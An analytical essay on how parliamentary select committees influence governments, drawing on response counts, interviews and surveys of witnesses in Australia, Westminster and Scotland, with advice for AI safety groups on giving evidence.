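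In March 2026 independent MPs and senators published their own count in a joint statement, David Pocock's *Government squanders Parliament's best work as committee reports pile up*. They counted 50 overdue responses to House and joint committee reports and more than 80 to Senate committee reports. Of the 50, more than half were over a year late and a quarter were over 18 months late. More than 3,500 people and organisations had contributed to those 50 inquiries. Kate Chaney said the overdue subjects included AI. The count of 50 may be lower than the Speaker's 67 because the independents counted only from 2022, or because the government had replied to some reports in the meantime. In January 2026 the latest list on the Australian Senate's *Government responses outstanding to committee reports* was from June 2025, too early to confirm the Senate figure.

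A report can have an effect even when the government has not formally responded to it. In September 2014 a joint committee published *Pivot North*, on developing northern Australia. In June 2015 the government announced funding for several of the report's recommended measures, but it did not formally respond until October 2017. Brennan considers this case an exception.

Committees can do little to force a better answer. After a House committee reported on crimes at sea in 2013, the government agreed outright to two of the committee's eleven recommendations. The committee was unhappy with this response and opened an inquiry into it. It repeated most of the rejected recommendations and asked for a reply within six months. The government replied after about 15 months and had not changed its position.

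### The online gambling report

The best-known unanswered report was *You win some, you lose more*, from a House inquiry into online gambling. A minister had referred the subject to the committee, whose chair, Peta Murphy, belonged to the governing Labor Party. The committee received 161 submissions and held 13 public hearings. Its June 2023 report was unanimous, according to Monash Lens' *All sides of politics backed ambitious gambling reforms*, and made 31 recommendations, including a phase-out of gambling advertising. If Monk's first model still held, the government would have been more than 95% likely to accept at least one recommendation from a unanimous House report of that length, even with average press coverage.

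The Australian Government (2026) replied on 12 May 2026, about 1,050 days after the report. It "noted" all 31 recommendations and formally accepted none. It described reforms it had announced in April and said the committee's work had informed them. The reforms included a limit of three gambling advertisements an hour on each television channel between 6 am and 8.30 pm, and a ban during live sport in the same hours. Online platforms could show gambling advertisements only to logged-in adults who had not opted out.

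Chaney, a member of the committee, complained in *Government burying response to Murphy report* (2026) that the package related to three or four of the recommendations at best. A researcher using the government's labels would record an acceptance rate of zero. Under Monk's rules, which count achieving a similar result by different means as partial agreement, Chaney's estimate would give a rate of 10–13%.

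A Senate legislation committee endorsed the reforms in August 2026 (Evans, 2026, *Australian government pushes last-minute opt-out gambling ad register despite inquiry warnings*), and they became law soon afterwards. Murphy's widower, Rod Glover, said the legislation felt like progress but fell well short of the inquiry's recommendations (McCullough, 2026, *'Mixed emotions' on gambling reforms*). The economist John Quiggin doubts that even the hourly limit will achieve much, because companies can switch from short advertisements to 60-second ones (Quiggin, 2026, *The strongest ever gambling reforms*).

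Quiggin also describes fierce opposition to a ban from the gambling and media industries. Labor backbencher Mike Freelander said in late 2025 that a ban would pass if MPs had a conscience vote. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, would not allow one and said that Labor voted as a bloc. Committee members from every party represented had supported a ban, but the decision belonged to ministers, who had made no commitment.

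## Interviews with ministers, officials and committee members

It is hard to tell from the Australian government's reply to the online gambling report how much credit the committee deserves for the reforms. Counts of such replies miss informal influence and include changes that were already planned, so researchers have also interviewed the people involved. An official who worked on a policy may know whether a draft existed before the inquiry began.

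Russell and Benton, whose count produced the 40% acceptance rate, also carried out more than 50 interviews for *Selective Influence*. They used these to identify seven forms of influence that a count of recommendations does not measure. The Centre for Governance and Scrutiny (CfGS), which advises local councils, lists them as influencing policy debate, providing expert evidence, spotlighting issues, brokering in disputes, holding government and others accountable, exposure, and "generating fear". CfGS uses "generating fear" to mean anticipated reactions to a committee's scrutiny.

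### The seven forms in practice

Several good examples come from a hearing that House of Commons committee chairs held in April 2019, published as the Liaison Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2019). The witnesses included Una O'Brien, the head civil servant at the Department of Health until 2016; Richard Mottram, who ran several departments between 1992 and 2007; and Charles Clarke, a former cabinet minister.

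A committee can contribute to debate by turning its members into advocates. Andrew Tyrie, a Conservative MP, chaired the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, a temporary joint committee set up after the financial crisis. Marsh's *The Commons Select Committee System in the 2015-2020 Parliament* reports Tyrie's argument that such inquiries give critical backbenchers from every party the knowledge to press colleagues and ministers. The commission's members did this for the legislation it had recommended, against opposition from the government and the interests affected. Tyrie was describing a commission he had chaired, but a count of government responses would not include the members' work after the report.

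Committees also bring together evidence that is scattered or easy to ignore. O'Brien told the Liaison Sub-Committee about a Health and Social Care Committee report on antimicrobial resistance, in which microbes stop responding to drugs. The committee timed the report to feed into a new government strategy and pointed out that some of the government's own advisers wanted more visible leadership from ministers. O'Brien was sure the report had made a big impact, but she was judging from outside the department, which she had left two years before the report came out in 2018.

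Spotlighting means drawing attention to a subject so that it moves up the government's list of priorities. O'Brien's example was childhood obesity, on which the health committee reported in 2015, 2017 and 2018. She thought the committee's persistence had kept pressure on the government over a problem ministers found extremely hard to tackle.

A committee can broker agreement between people on different sides. Mottram credited the Public Administration Committee with an important part in developing a civil service code and in the decision to have a civil service Act. Its cross-party membership helped to win support across parliament for an impartial civil service, which would be harder for a minister from one party. Ministers and officials actively backed this work, so the committee was helping a willing government to reach a lasting settlement.

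Questioning can serve accountability even if no recommendation follows. In 2011, the Home Affairs Committee questioned the police about their response to that summer's riots. Marsh quotes Hannah White, a researcher and former committee official, who judged that the public could see elected politicians paying attention.

Inquiries can expose information that an organisation would prefer to keep private. After the Royal Bank of Scotland nearly collapsed, the Treasury Committee made the Financial Services Authority, then the banking regulator, publish a full report on what had happened. According to Marsh, the regulator had tried to avoid this. This is the strongest of these examples of counterfactual influence, because a reluctant regulator would probably not have published the report without pressure from the committee.

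Anticipated reactions are the least visible of the seven forms of influence. Asked whether a committee's interest was useful or just a distraction, Mottram told the Liaison Sub-Committee that it "keeps you on your toes". As a middle-ranking and then senior defence official, he had found the committee's questions a serious test of how well he knew his subject. According to CfGS, Russell and Benton thought this form of influence could be the most important.

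### What makes a committee effective

White's *Select committees under scrutiny* (Institute for Government, 2015) drew on more than forty interviews, plus roundtables and informal meetings. It examined the Home Affairs Committee, the Defence Committee and the banking commission in the 2010–15 parliament. For each one, White compared what members, committee staff, ministers and civil servants, and interested outsiders thought had worked, according to a companion paper from the institute. Disagreement between these groups could reveal self-serving claims.

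White's interviewees thought the three committees were best at finding new evidence and making government more open, and weaker at analysing evidence and helping departments learn from mistakes. According to Marsh, White also found that committees seldom designed their work to reach people outside government who might then influence it.

White identified six sources of committees' influence, which CfGS lists as status, formal powers, relationships, expertise, respect and communications. The Institute for Government advised committees to work harder on the softer sources, such as expertise and relationships, and to be less quick to rely on status and formal powers. Much of a committee's influence depends on individuals. The Ministry of Defence had three secretaries of state in five years, and White judged that who held the post was probably the biggest single factor in whether the Defence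 Committee had any effect. After a series of leaks that nobody attributed to the committee, one secretary of state barred civil servants from speaking to it without formal permission from ministers.

The Home Affairs Committee instead followed the news. It kept time at the end of its hearings for breaking stories and called other hearings at short notice. This brought heavy press coverage, but Marsh reports that the longer-term effects were less certain and that some sessions went badly for the departments and officials involved. White writes in an article on the findings that when the team asked about this committee's impact, many more people mentioned its hearings than its reports. That may be partly because a televised confrontation is easier to remember than a report. White warned that committees find apologies and resignations attractive because they can easily claim credit for them,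 even if the policy stays the same.

In several of the cases that insiders described as successes, the committee acted while a decision was still open or kept returning to the subject. O'Brien told the Liaison Sub-Committee how quickly the health committee had responded in early 2012 to the scandal over faulty PIP breast implants. The government had announced two reviews, which were controversial because they were internal, and the committee soon held public hearings on what had happened to the women affected. O'Brien also thought the health committee had more influence on adolescent mental health when it reported jointly with the education committee than when it had worked alone. Cross-party agreement probably helped too. The Treasury Committee, which had forced the publication of the report on the Royal Bank of Scotland, published 65 reports in that parliament without a dissent, according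 to Marsh.

Timeliness, persistence and unanimity are features of cases that people chose because they had gone well. Nobody has checked how many failed inquiries also had these features, so the list is more useful as practical advice than as an explanation of success.

Russell and Benton also found recurring weaknesses, which CfGS lists as short-termism, poor preparation and questioning, lack of a research base, badly drafted reports and recommendations, and poor follow-through. Some of the fault lay with government, which supplied weak evidence and responses. For a group that has persuaded a committee to take up its proposal, bad drafting and poor follow-through are the most worrying of these, because a department can accept a vague recommendation and do nothing if nobody checks.

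The House of Commons Liaison Committee took up many of these complaints in its own review of the system, published in September 2019 after written evidence and hearings, including the one with O'Brien, Mottram and Clarke. The House had first endorsed a list of "core tasks" for select committees in 2002. Mottram called the tasks huge, and the Liaison Committee proposed a shorter list that also covered how committees should work. It wanted each committee to publish a strategy at the start of a parliament and consult on it, so that members could weigh the number of inquiries against their depth and leave time for follow-up. It also said calls for evidence should give people with few resources enough time to reply. For a year it would monitor government responses and refer departments whose replies were persistently late or poor to the Leader of the House of Commons, the minister responsible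 for government business there.

It also suggested that committees could ask a department for its research evidence before an inquiry began. Researchers would benefit too, because a dated record of what the department already knew would help them tell later whether the committee had added anything.

The review agrees with the earlier research but does not independently confirm it, because Russell and White both gave evidence at the April 2019 hearing and the chairs who wrote the review were assessing their own committees. The review is a good guide to what experienced chairs thought was going wrong, but it did not measure whether the proposed changes would increase their influence.

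In 2020 the Health and Social Care Committee tried a more systematic kind of follow-up by commissioning a panel of experts to judge the government's progress on its own promises. The first evaluations covered maternity, mental health and cancer services and the health workforce. Peckham, Dacre and colleagues (2022), who were members of the panel, report in *Enhancing the Scrutiny Role of Select Committees* that nobody had systematically graded a government department against its own commitments before. Their favourable view of the panel needs outside confirmation, but the method deals directly with poor follow-through, since departments know that someone may later grade their progress.

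### Do anticipated reactions matter most?

Departments probably prepare for questioning. O'Brien told the Liaison Sub-Committee that in nearly six years she had appeared 28 times before the Public Accounts Committee and about a dozen times before the health committee. Someone who expects to explain a decision in public has a reason to find its weak points first. According to Marsh, White's interviews showed that departments adapted their internal processes to what they expected committees to do, where those committees behaved predictably.

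The clearest evidence that officials changed a particular policy because they expected ministers to be questioned on it would be a draft they altered after the committee announced its inquiry, with a note saying that ministers could not defend the earlier version at a hearing. A researcher could also compare similar policies with and without an inquiry. But committees often choose subjects that are already in the news, so the researcher would have to separate the effect of the inquiry from that of the press, and show that officials had improved the policy and not just the minister's briefing.

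Interviews can establish that something happens and suggest how, but they can't show that anticipated reactions matter *most*. To show that, researchers would have to measure all seven forms of influence on a common scale. The claim that anticipated reactions are "the most important" therefore rests on the impressions of people who each saw part of the system.

Insiders also have reasons to overstate the effect. Members and committee staff want their work to matter, and it is easy to claim credit for a change that never became public. Officials lose little by saying, especially in front of MPs, that scrutiny keeps them alert. Mottram praised the Public Administration Committee with one of its former chairs probably in the room, and joked about it. When the Liaison Sub-Committee asked him for an inquiry by a departmental committee that had made a difference, he could not think of one, though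 he did not doubt that there had been some. O'Brien had gone back through the health committee's hearings since 2010 and found plenty of examples. The number of successes an interviewee reports may therefore depend on how much they have looked up beforehand.

Some of the testimony suggests that ordinary committees inspire only moderate fear. O'Brien said she had several times wondered why the health committee was not as tough on her as the Public Accounts Committee. Clarke thought that some of the 25 public bodies he had dealt with in education suffered because no committee had examined them, and proposed a formal inquiry into each such body once every parliament. A fixed schedule would add little if the possibility of an inquiry were enough to keep organisations alert. Together with White's point about predictability, this suggests that anticipation is strong where questioning is frequent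 or certain and much weaker elsewhere.

Ministers can also make an inquiry look more influential than it was. Clarke told the chairs that a minister considering reform can encourage a committee to examine the problem and so prepare the way for change. The report then precedes the policy, even though the minister was already interested in reform. Encouraging an inquiry can also backfire. Clarke had encouraged the Home Affairs Committee to look into foreign national prisoners, and called it a "boomerang decision" that he had lived with ever since.

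Defenders of the committees reply that it is unfair to demand visible evidence of influence that works by preventing problems. A department that fixes a weak policy because it expects a hostile hearing may leave the committee nothing to criticise. Defenders can also point out that civil servants gain little from crediting parliament, which makes them more believable when they do.

Later research using a different method gives the defenders some support. *The Role of Select Committees*, a chapter in a 2017 book by Russell and Daniel Gover, examines 12 government bills and finds that committees had extensive influence on them by setting the agenda, informing members, shaping debate and encouraging amendments. One official told Russell and Gover that ministers took committee reports seriously as the work of "a bunch of serious people" who had listened to evidence, rather than of one maverick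 MP.

Following bills through parliament is a better test than asking people for their general impressions, and the results make it hard to argue that committees matter only when the government accepts their recommendations in its response. But agendas, debates and amendments are mostly visible influence, and the findings do not show that invisible influence is larger. It is reasonable to believe that anticipated reactions are common and that counts therefore miss some real influence, but their rank among the seven is unproved.

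### What an outside group can use

Providing evidence is the form most open to outsiders, since anyone can answer a call for it. White found that committees are better at uncovering evidence than at analysing it, so analysis would probably be more useful to them than another set of raw results. For example, an AI safety group could compare test results for several frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models of the time) and explain what they imply for a particular law.

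A group can support accountability with little effort by sending the committee the exact wording and date of a ministerial promise, with a question about what has happened since. Supporting exposure is harder, because the group needs information that is not yet public, or enough knowledge to tell the committee which document to ask for. For example, a group that knows a regulator has an unpublished assessment can point the committee to it without having seen it.

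Spotlighting suits a group that can stay with a subject for years. If a committee consults on its strategy at the start of a parliament, as the House of Commons Liaison Committee recommended, the group can propose a subject before the committee's programme fills up. After the report appears, the group can contribute to debate by taking the findings to journalists, professional bodies and MPs outside the committee. Committees seldom plan for those audiences, so perhaps nobody else is doing this.

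A group that people associate with one side of an argument is poorly suited to brokering. One way round this is a joint submission with an AI developer or a trade association, if the group and its partner can agree on something specific.

A group can't produce anticipated reactions by itself, because a department prepares for the committee's questions, not the group's. But the group can make use of that preparation. Mottram said that parts of a department may welcome an inquiry because it brings attention to something they already care about. Once a committee announces a hearing with a minister, those officials need answers by a fixed date. They may then be more receptive than usual to a group that sends them a workable proposal as well as submitting it to the committee. If the department adopts the idea before the hearing, the group will probably never be able to prove that it helped.

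## Surveys of who gives evidence

Anyone can send written evidence to a British select committee, but only people who hear about the inquiry and think it worth their time do so. The committee chooses who speaks at its hearings, which have room for far fewer people.

### Written evidence and invitations to speak

In *Who Gives Evidence to Parliamentary Committees?*, Pedersen, Halpin and Rasmussen (2015) recorded more than 20,000 contacts between committees and outsiders over a year in Britain, Denmark and the Netherlands. Britain accounted for 6,393 written contributions and 2,054 appearances at hearings, from August 2010 to July 2011. Some of this evidence went to bill committees, where the party whips in effect choose the witnesses.

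| Contributor | Share of written evidence | Share of oral evidence | Appearances per 100 written contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central government | 7.1% | 22.8% | 103 |
| Interest groups | 35.4% | 32.8% | 30 |
| Private companies | 11.6% | 11.7% | 32 |
| Experts | 5.0% | 8.5% | 55 |
| Think tanks, foundations and similar bodies | 5.4% | 5.9% | 35 |
| Individuals | 18.5% | 2.0% | 3 |

The table leaves out councils, other public bodies and politicians. "Interest groups" are membership organisations, such as trade associations and unions, so a research group without members would probably count as a think tank. The last column does not measure the chance of being invited to appear, because some witnesses never submit written evidence and others appear several times.

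Central government made almost a quarter of the appearances to give oral evidence. Everyone else made 5,937 written contributions and 1,586 oral appearances. Members of the public gave written evidence but were almost absent from the oral sessions, while experts made up a larger share of oral than of written evidence. When central government is excluded, interest groups' share rises from 38% of written evidence to 42% of oral evidence. When it is included, their share falls slightly, but only because ministers' departments made so many of the appearances.

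Invitations made a bigger difference in the Netherlands. Interest groups supplied 45% of uninvited evidence to Dutch committees and 31% of invited evidence, while experts supplied 3% of uninvited evidence and 13% of invited evidence. Pedersen and colleagues could not make the same comparison for Denmark because its committees have no formal system of invitations.

They also found that a few organisations dominated hearings less than they dominated written evidence. In Britain, the most active 23% of organisations supplied half of the written evidence, and the most active 27% supplied half of the oral evidence. In the Netherlands, the figures were 13% and 24%. The British gap is small and may exist partly because hearings had a third as many places, which gave organisations fewer chances to appear repeatedly. Hearings did, however, include fewer people than written evidence, and almost no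 members of the general public.

### Who speaks at Westminster

Geddes (2018), in *Committee Hearings of the UK Parliament*, classified 3,225 witnesses at 1,238 hearings of 24 Commons committees between May 2013 and May 2014. Ministers, civil servants and other public sector witnesses made up 45%. Geddes divided the remaining 1,781 as follows.

| Witnesses from outside government and the public sector | Number | Share |
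|---|---|---|
| Charities and campaign groups | 364 | 20% |
| Private companies | 345 | 19% |
| Universities and other academic bodies | 260 | 15% |
| Business and trade associations | 206 | 12% |
| Professional associations | 182 | 10% |
| Think tanks and research institutes | 109 | 6% |
| Trade unions | 67 | 4% |
| Service users and members of the public | 13 | 1% |
| Others, including politicians | 235 | 13% |

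Companies and business associations together had 31% of these places, slightly more than charities, campaign groups and think tanks (27%). Within each sector, large and well-known organisations supplied the most witnesses. Multinationals supplied 46% of company witnesses, compared with 19% from small and medium-sized businesses. Three-quarters of university witnesses came from the Russell Group of research-intensive universities, which includes Oxford and Cambridge.

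*Parliamentary select committees*, an earlier report by Berry and Kippin for the research organisation Democratic Audit, listed all 583 witnesses who appeared before Commons, Lords and joint committees between 8 October and 7 November 2013. The public sector supplied 41% of them, non-profits 20% and the private sector 18%. Trade associations sent 55 witnesses and trade unions only eight, six of them from the Police Federation.

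Berry and Kippin classed 120 witnesses (21%) as independent experts. Experts made up 39% of witnesses at Lords committees but 14% at Commons committees, which spend much of their time questioning the departments they oversee. The expert category included MPs and peers who were not ministers, who made up more than 10% of all Lords witnesses. Without them, the Lords share would be below 29%, still about twice the Commons share. A research group with no members and no company behind it therefore seems to have a better chance of being called to give evidence in the Lords.

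The 14% for the Commons fits Geddes's figures, in which academics, think tank staff, unaffiliated experts, MPs and peers together make up 13.7% of witnesses. The two classifications are therefore compatible, but Geddes's figures don't independently confirm the 14%, because the month Berry and Kippin studied falls within the session Geddes studied.

Men made up 75% of the witnesses in Berry and Kippin's study and 83% of the independent experts. They also made up 75% of central government witnesses, whom committees can seldom choose. Committees had more freedom to choose the experts, yet that group was less balanced. This doesn't prove that they overlooked qualified women, because senior experts in some fields may have been mostly men. But it makes it harder to blame the imbalance entirely on witnesses whom committees had to hear.

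The House of Commons began publishing figures in 2015–16, and by the 2017–19 session the share of women among witnesses whom committees were free to choose had risen eight percentage points to about 36% (Bates, Geddes and colleagues, 2019, *Why can't some select committees get a female witness?*). Committees with more women members tended to hear more women in 2015–16. Their subjects may partly explain this, since women make up a larger share of professionals in education than in defence, and perhaps of the MPs who want to join those committees. The House sets no similar target for the balance between companies, campaigners and academics.

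### The Scottish Parliament

The founders of the Scottish Parliament wanted its committees to draw in groups that politics had usually left out. But a study of the parliament's first two sessions by Halpin and colleagues (2012) found that national and local government contributed most often to committees' work on legislation. Individuals came next, but they gave most of their evidence in writing and few were invited to speak. The study also found a core of organisations that took part in a large minority of the issues debated.

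*Committee witnesses*, a briefing for the Scottish Parliament by Bochel and Berthier, is based on research in 2017. They classified witnesses from three parliamentary years and interviewed 38 members and staff. About three-fifths of the witnesses were men, a more even balance than at Westminster in 2013–14, though the proportion varied widely between committees.

The similarity to Westminster suggests that an open and participatory design does not by itself bring in many new witnesses. Scottish committees also examine bills, which leaves them less time for their own inquiries.

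### Why committees call the same people

Geddes spent 14 weeks in the House of Commons Committee Office and interviewed 43 members, chairs and staff. Committees choose the witnesses they do partly because they want a politically balanced panel, which matters more to them than social diversity. They also want the session to run smoothly, so they prefer witnesses who are confident at Westminster and known to speak well. Timetables are tight, especially when a committee reacts to the news. Some witnesses are unavoidable, such as the minister responsible or the head of a company at the centre of a scandal.

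Associations have a further advantage because one witness can report the views of hundreds of members. This saves the committee time, but it has to rely on the association to represent its members fairly. Bochel and Berthier recommended that committees examine associations' claims to speak for their members.

*Between Diversity, Representation and 'Best Evidence'* (Elstub and Beswick, 2019) draws on 60 interviews with Commons staff and committee chairs. One staff member said that "at two days' notice you'll call the usual suspects" because there is no time to find out who else exists. Some chairs gave their staff a list of preferred witnesses at the start, while others left the staff fairly free to choose. An outside group that wants to speak would therefore benefit from making itself known to both the chair and the staff before the inquiry starts.

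Staff also had reason to be cautious about inviting unusual witnesses. Panels usually have only three or four witnesses, so one who freezes or antagonises the members wastes much of the session. Some staff said members had blamed them when an unusual witness performed poorly, and thought they would not have been blamed with a typical panel.

Other causes lie with the people and organisations that might give evidence, who have to hear about the inquiry, find time to write, and know what a committee can use. Bochel and Berthier note that the necessary knowledge and resources are concentrated in certain organisations and parts of society. Pedersen and colleagues add that motives differ. Membership groups lobby partly to show their members that they are active, so they may take part even when they expect to change little. A company or university has less reason to spend time on an inquiry it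 doesn't expect to influence.

Distance from London also affects who gives evidence, though the figures probably overstate its effect. Among the witnesses Geddes studied from outside government and the public sector, 47% were based in London, 18% in the rest of southern England and 4% abroad. But Geddes often had to use the location of the head office instead of where the witness worked, and many companies and charities have their headquarters in London. The data for academics are more reliable, and 38% of them came from London. Berry's *New analysis reveals what types of organisation give evidence* put the figure at 44% for the single month in Democratic Audit's study.

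A small group can reduce these disadvantages with little effort by telling the clerk who could speak, on what topics, and how much notice they would need. It can't do much if the chair has already settled the witness list.

### Widening participation and "best evidence"

Almost everyone Elstub and Beswick interviewed wanted committees to hear from a wider range of people. Their main reason was that it improved the evidence, not that the public had a right to be heard. Staff described members who had publicly changed a firmly held position after meeting people affected by a policy.

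Yet the interviewees ranked oral evidence from experts at Westminster above what committees learned on visits or in informal meetings. "People bring problems, experts bring solutions", one chair said. Committees therefore often met members of the public elsewhere, partly out of concern that a formal hearing would intimidate them. One clerk worried that this amounted to welcoming women to gentle sessions while keeping them out of the formal ones.

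The arrangement protects inexperienced witnesses, and some of them probably say more in a village hall than in a committee room. But it also means that they describe what went wrong while others propose remedies in public and on the record. When committees did want someone with direct experience at a hearing, very few people met their requirements. One clerk complained that they wanted "the moon on a stick", someone with direct experience who was also articulate, fairly typical of their community, and able to discuss policy.

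Two Commons committees sought a more representative way to consult the public by sponsoring a citizens' assembly on paying for adult social care, in which randomly selected people heard and discussed balanced evidence. Interviewees liked the method for broad, contentious questions but thought public engagement added little to technical inquiries. Committees would probably treat much of AI regulation as technical, which would leave more hearing time to familiar experts and companies.

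When interviewers asked which witnesses had made a difference, chairs and members mostly named activists rooted in their communities and scientists who could present compelling data accessibly. This suggests that an AI safety group should send the researcher who ran the tests, if that person can explain them plainly, rather than its director.

Bochel and Berthier proposed that committees read the written evidence before choosing their witnesses, or at least keep some places free until they have read it. Otherwise a strong submission from an unfamiliar group arrives too late for the group to be invited. Reading takes staff time, however, and the School of Social and Political Science at the University of Edinburgh reports that a later study by Geddes found the volume of evidence growing and committee staff under pressure.

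### Inquiries into AI

Few studies count who gives evidence to technology inquiries. The closest is *Lost in Translation* (2025), which counts responses to an Australian government consultation on AI. Of 447 respondents, 36% were individuals, 30% were companies or trade associations, 15% were universities, think tanks or other research bodies, and about 15% were non-profits. A government department ran the consultation, so the proportions may differ for a parliamentary inquiry.

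Each official transcript of oral evidence begins with the witnesses' names and employers, which makes it simple to tally witnesses by employer. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023) inquiry examined the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The following tally covers three of its sessions, one on 19 September and two on 17 October 2023, and classifies witnesses by their employer at the time.

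| Employer | Witnesses | Organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 4 | IBM, BT, Applied XL, Air Street Capital |
| Universities | 2 | Southampton, Glasgow |
| Research institutes | 2 | Alan Turing Institute, Ada Lovelace Institute |
| Trade associations | 1 | techUK |
| Innovation agencies | 1 | Digital Catapult |

Half of the ten witnesses spoke for business, compared with 31% of non-government witnesses in Geddes's data. None came from a campaign group or an organisation devoted to AI safety. But the committee heard 41 experts in all, according to Holyrood's *The puzzle of generative AI policymaking*, and all four company witnesses appeared in one session. Ten witnesses from three sessions are therefore not enough to establish the balance of the whole inquiry.

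The choice of categories also affects the results, because people in AI often move between universities and companies. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), which covers US Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, places the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio in both academia and the technology industry. A count that allowed only one label per witness could make industry look more or less dominant, depending on which label was chosen.

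Some witnesses give evidence repeatedly. Katherine Holden of techUK, who spoke at one of the Lords sessions, had also appeared at the first hearing of a House of Commons inquiry into AI governance, according to UK Parliament's transcript. At a hearing of the Joint Committee on Human Rights, the chair called one witness, Silkie Carlo, director of the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, "no stranger" to the committee.

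The same committee's inquiry into human rights and the regulation of AI shows that witnesses can be invited in more than one way. The committee heard an academic and a lawyer on 2 July 2025, according to the transcript of the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025) session. Its call for written evidence ran from 25 July to 5 September, according to ECNL's *Innovation thrives when rights come first* (2025). Sarah Kiden then spoke on 29 October on the basis of a submission by Kiden, Yazdanpanah and colleagues (2025). The submission may have led to her invitation, or the committee may have already known of the team's work.

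Most contributors to the Joint Committee on Human Rights inquiry probably gave only written evidence. The reference number of *Written evidence (RAI0087) submitted to the Joint Committee on Human Rights* (2026) suggests that there were at least 87 submissions. But the committee did hear from an AI safety group on 14 January 2026, when Iulian Serban of LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer designs for AI, appeared alongside the heads of two companies.

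### Access and influence

A count of witnesses does not measure whether a committee followed their evidence. Government departments are among the most frequent witnesses, but they often appear to defend a policy that the committee goes on to criticise. Members may likewise call a company for its advice or to have it explain its conduct. UK Parliament's transcript shows that the House of Commons inquiry into AI governance questioned a panel that included Microsoft and Google. A count would have recorded two company appearances whatever the members made of the answers.

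Counts of witnesses also miss a group that did not testify, even if a member took a question for the minister from its submission or an association repeated its proposal at the hearing.

Even if frequent witnesses usually get what they want, their testimony may not be the reason. Large associations and well-known institutes also meet ministers, brief journalists and answer government consultations, and committees invite them partly because they are already prominent. To separate the effect of testifying from that of prominence, a researcher would need to compare similar groups that did and did not testify, and check whether the committee adopted proposals that only the witnesses had made.

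## Studies of what committees do with evidence

The largest study of how British committees use the evidence they receive is *UK parliamentary select committees* (2020), by the LSE GV314 Group, the staff and students of an undergraduate research course at the London School of Economics. The group surveyed 919 people who had given evidence and counted how often 21 committee reports cited their witnesses.

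### What witnesses think they achieved

The survey ran in February and March 2019, and just over half of the people invited replied. Most had contributed to Commons inquiries in the year from autumn 2017, and some to Lords inquiries, including one on AI. The group tried to exclude ministers, MPs and civil servants. About half of the respondents had given only written evidence.

The group didn't ask people why they gave evidence, but their other answers suggest some reasons. 78% had made policy recommendations, 54% had criticised existing policy and 45% had spoken up for a particular group or interest. 48% said they would look for chances to give evidence again, and only 2% would try to avoid it. People who had only submitted written evidence were more likely to say they would look for chances (55%) than those who had appeared at a hearing (40%), even though they were much less likely to think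 they had made a difference. Influence is therefore probably not the only attraction. The group points out that witnesses can also use the publicity to improve their own standing or their organisation's.

Among the 753 respondents who rated their effect on the committee's report, 40% thought it was moderate or big and 36% thought it was small. Another 14% saw no sign that the committee had paid attention, and 10% didn't know.

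These ratings are probably too high. A third of written submissions took more than two days to write, and few people like to think they wasted that time. People who felt ignored may also have been less likely to answer the survey. And 62% of respondents broadly agreed with the committee's conclusions, so they could easily have mistaken agreement for influence.

### How often reports cite their witnesses

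The 21 reports, all from Commons committees, include the 2019 report on disinformation and "fake news". The committees took evidence from 2,244 witnesses. They cited each witness 1.4 times on average, but didn't cite 56% of them at all. The table shows these counts beside the survey answers, which mostly concern other inquiries.

| Form of evidence | Survey: moderate or big effect | Survey: no sign of attention | 21 reports: not cited | 21 reports: average citations |
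|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oral only | 48% | 7% | 32% | 3.0 |
| Oral and written | 62% | 5% | 32–33% | 2.5–2.8 |
| Written only | 22% | 23% | 67% | 0.8 |

Part of the gap between the two sources comes from who was in each sample. Private individuals made up 3% of the survey's respondents but more than a quarter of the witnesses in the 21 reports, largely because of an inquiry into dangerous dogs. Committees left 87% of these witnesses uncited. But even if all of them had given only written evidence, committees would still have left a little over half of the other written-only submissions uncited, more than twice the 23% of written-only survey respondents who saw no sign that the committee had paid attention to their evidence.

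The two measures also rank organisations differently. In the survey, 68% of respondents from think tanks claimed a moderate or big effect, compared with 29% of those from private firms. In the reports, committees cited companies 2.4 times on average, and interest groups and think tanks 1.4 times. The survey included fewer than 30 people from think tanks, so the 68% is imprecise. Committees may also cite companies to criticise them. Still, a think tank's opinion of its own influence is poor evidence for anyone deciding whether to fund more submissions.

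Hollin (2025), in *Who should mark the homework?*, traced the 51 written submissions to a 2021 Commons inquiry into concussion in sport. The report cited six of the seven submissions from charities, four of the six from families and four of the nine from sports governing bodies. It cited only four of the 13 from academics, each once. In the 21 reports, committees cited 55% of charity witnesses and 49% of academic and professional ones, so the concussion inquiry's wide gap between charities and academics may not be typical.

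The concussion inquiry received submissions from academics in law, engineering, sociology and other fields, but its report drew only on epidemiology and neuroscience. Both academics who appeared at its hearings were brain scientists. The committee cited one submission from neurologists for the general point that demand for research funds exceeded supply. Counting citations would make this look like a success for the neurologists, even though the point required no knowledge of the brain.

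*Tobacco Industry Engagement in the House of Commons* (Hawkins, 2024) compared the sources of a Commons report on e-cigarettes with the evidence the committee had received. Tobacco companies featured prominently in the written evidence and the hearings, while nobody sceptical of e-cigarettes' health benefits gave oral evidence. Hawkins concluded that the industry had opportunities for influence at every stage of the inquiry. This does not prove that a company changed a recommendation, and only four of the 16 members and staff approached agreed to an interview.

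### What members and clerks mean by "evidence"

*The webs of belief around 'evidence' in legislatures* (Geddes, 2020) found that committee members and clerks use the word "evidence" much as a court does, for whatever someone has formally submitted to the committee or told it at a hearing. One clerk said that a patient's letter about waiting over an hour to see a doctor would count. Researchers usually use the word for findings from a sound method. The study drew on a placement with a Commons committee, 46 interviews and a focus group of eight officials.

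A committee generally relies on what it has formally received, so a group with technical findings can't assume that the committee will consider its published paper. Under this definition of evidence, findings that the group submits have the same formal status as a stranger's opinion. Staff do treat the two differently, but both are called "evidence" regardless of how reliable they are.

Members also tend to think in terms of a case for and a case against, and clerks need to keep members of every party satisfied. Geddes found that they therefore put political balance and breadth ahead of quality. In the focus group, a clerk complained of having to give equal weight to the few people on the wrong side of an argument. In another case, two members thought an inquiry into charities had heard too many people from charities, so staff brought in a right-wing think tank to appease them. This habit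 could hurt an AI safety group if a committee pairs its test results with a confident witness who has none. It could also help the group, because committees may hear a view with few supporters for the sake of balance.

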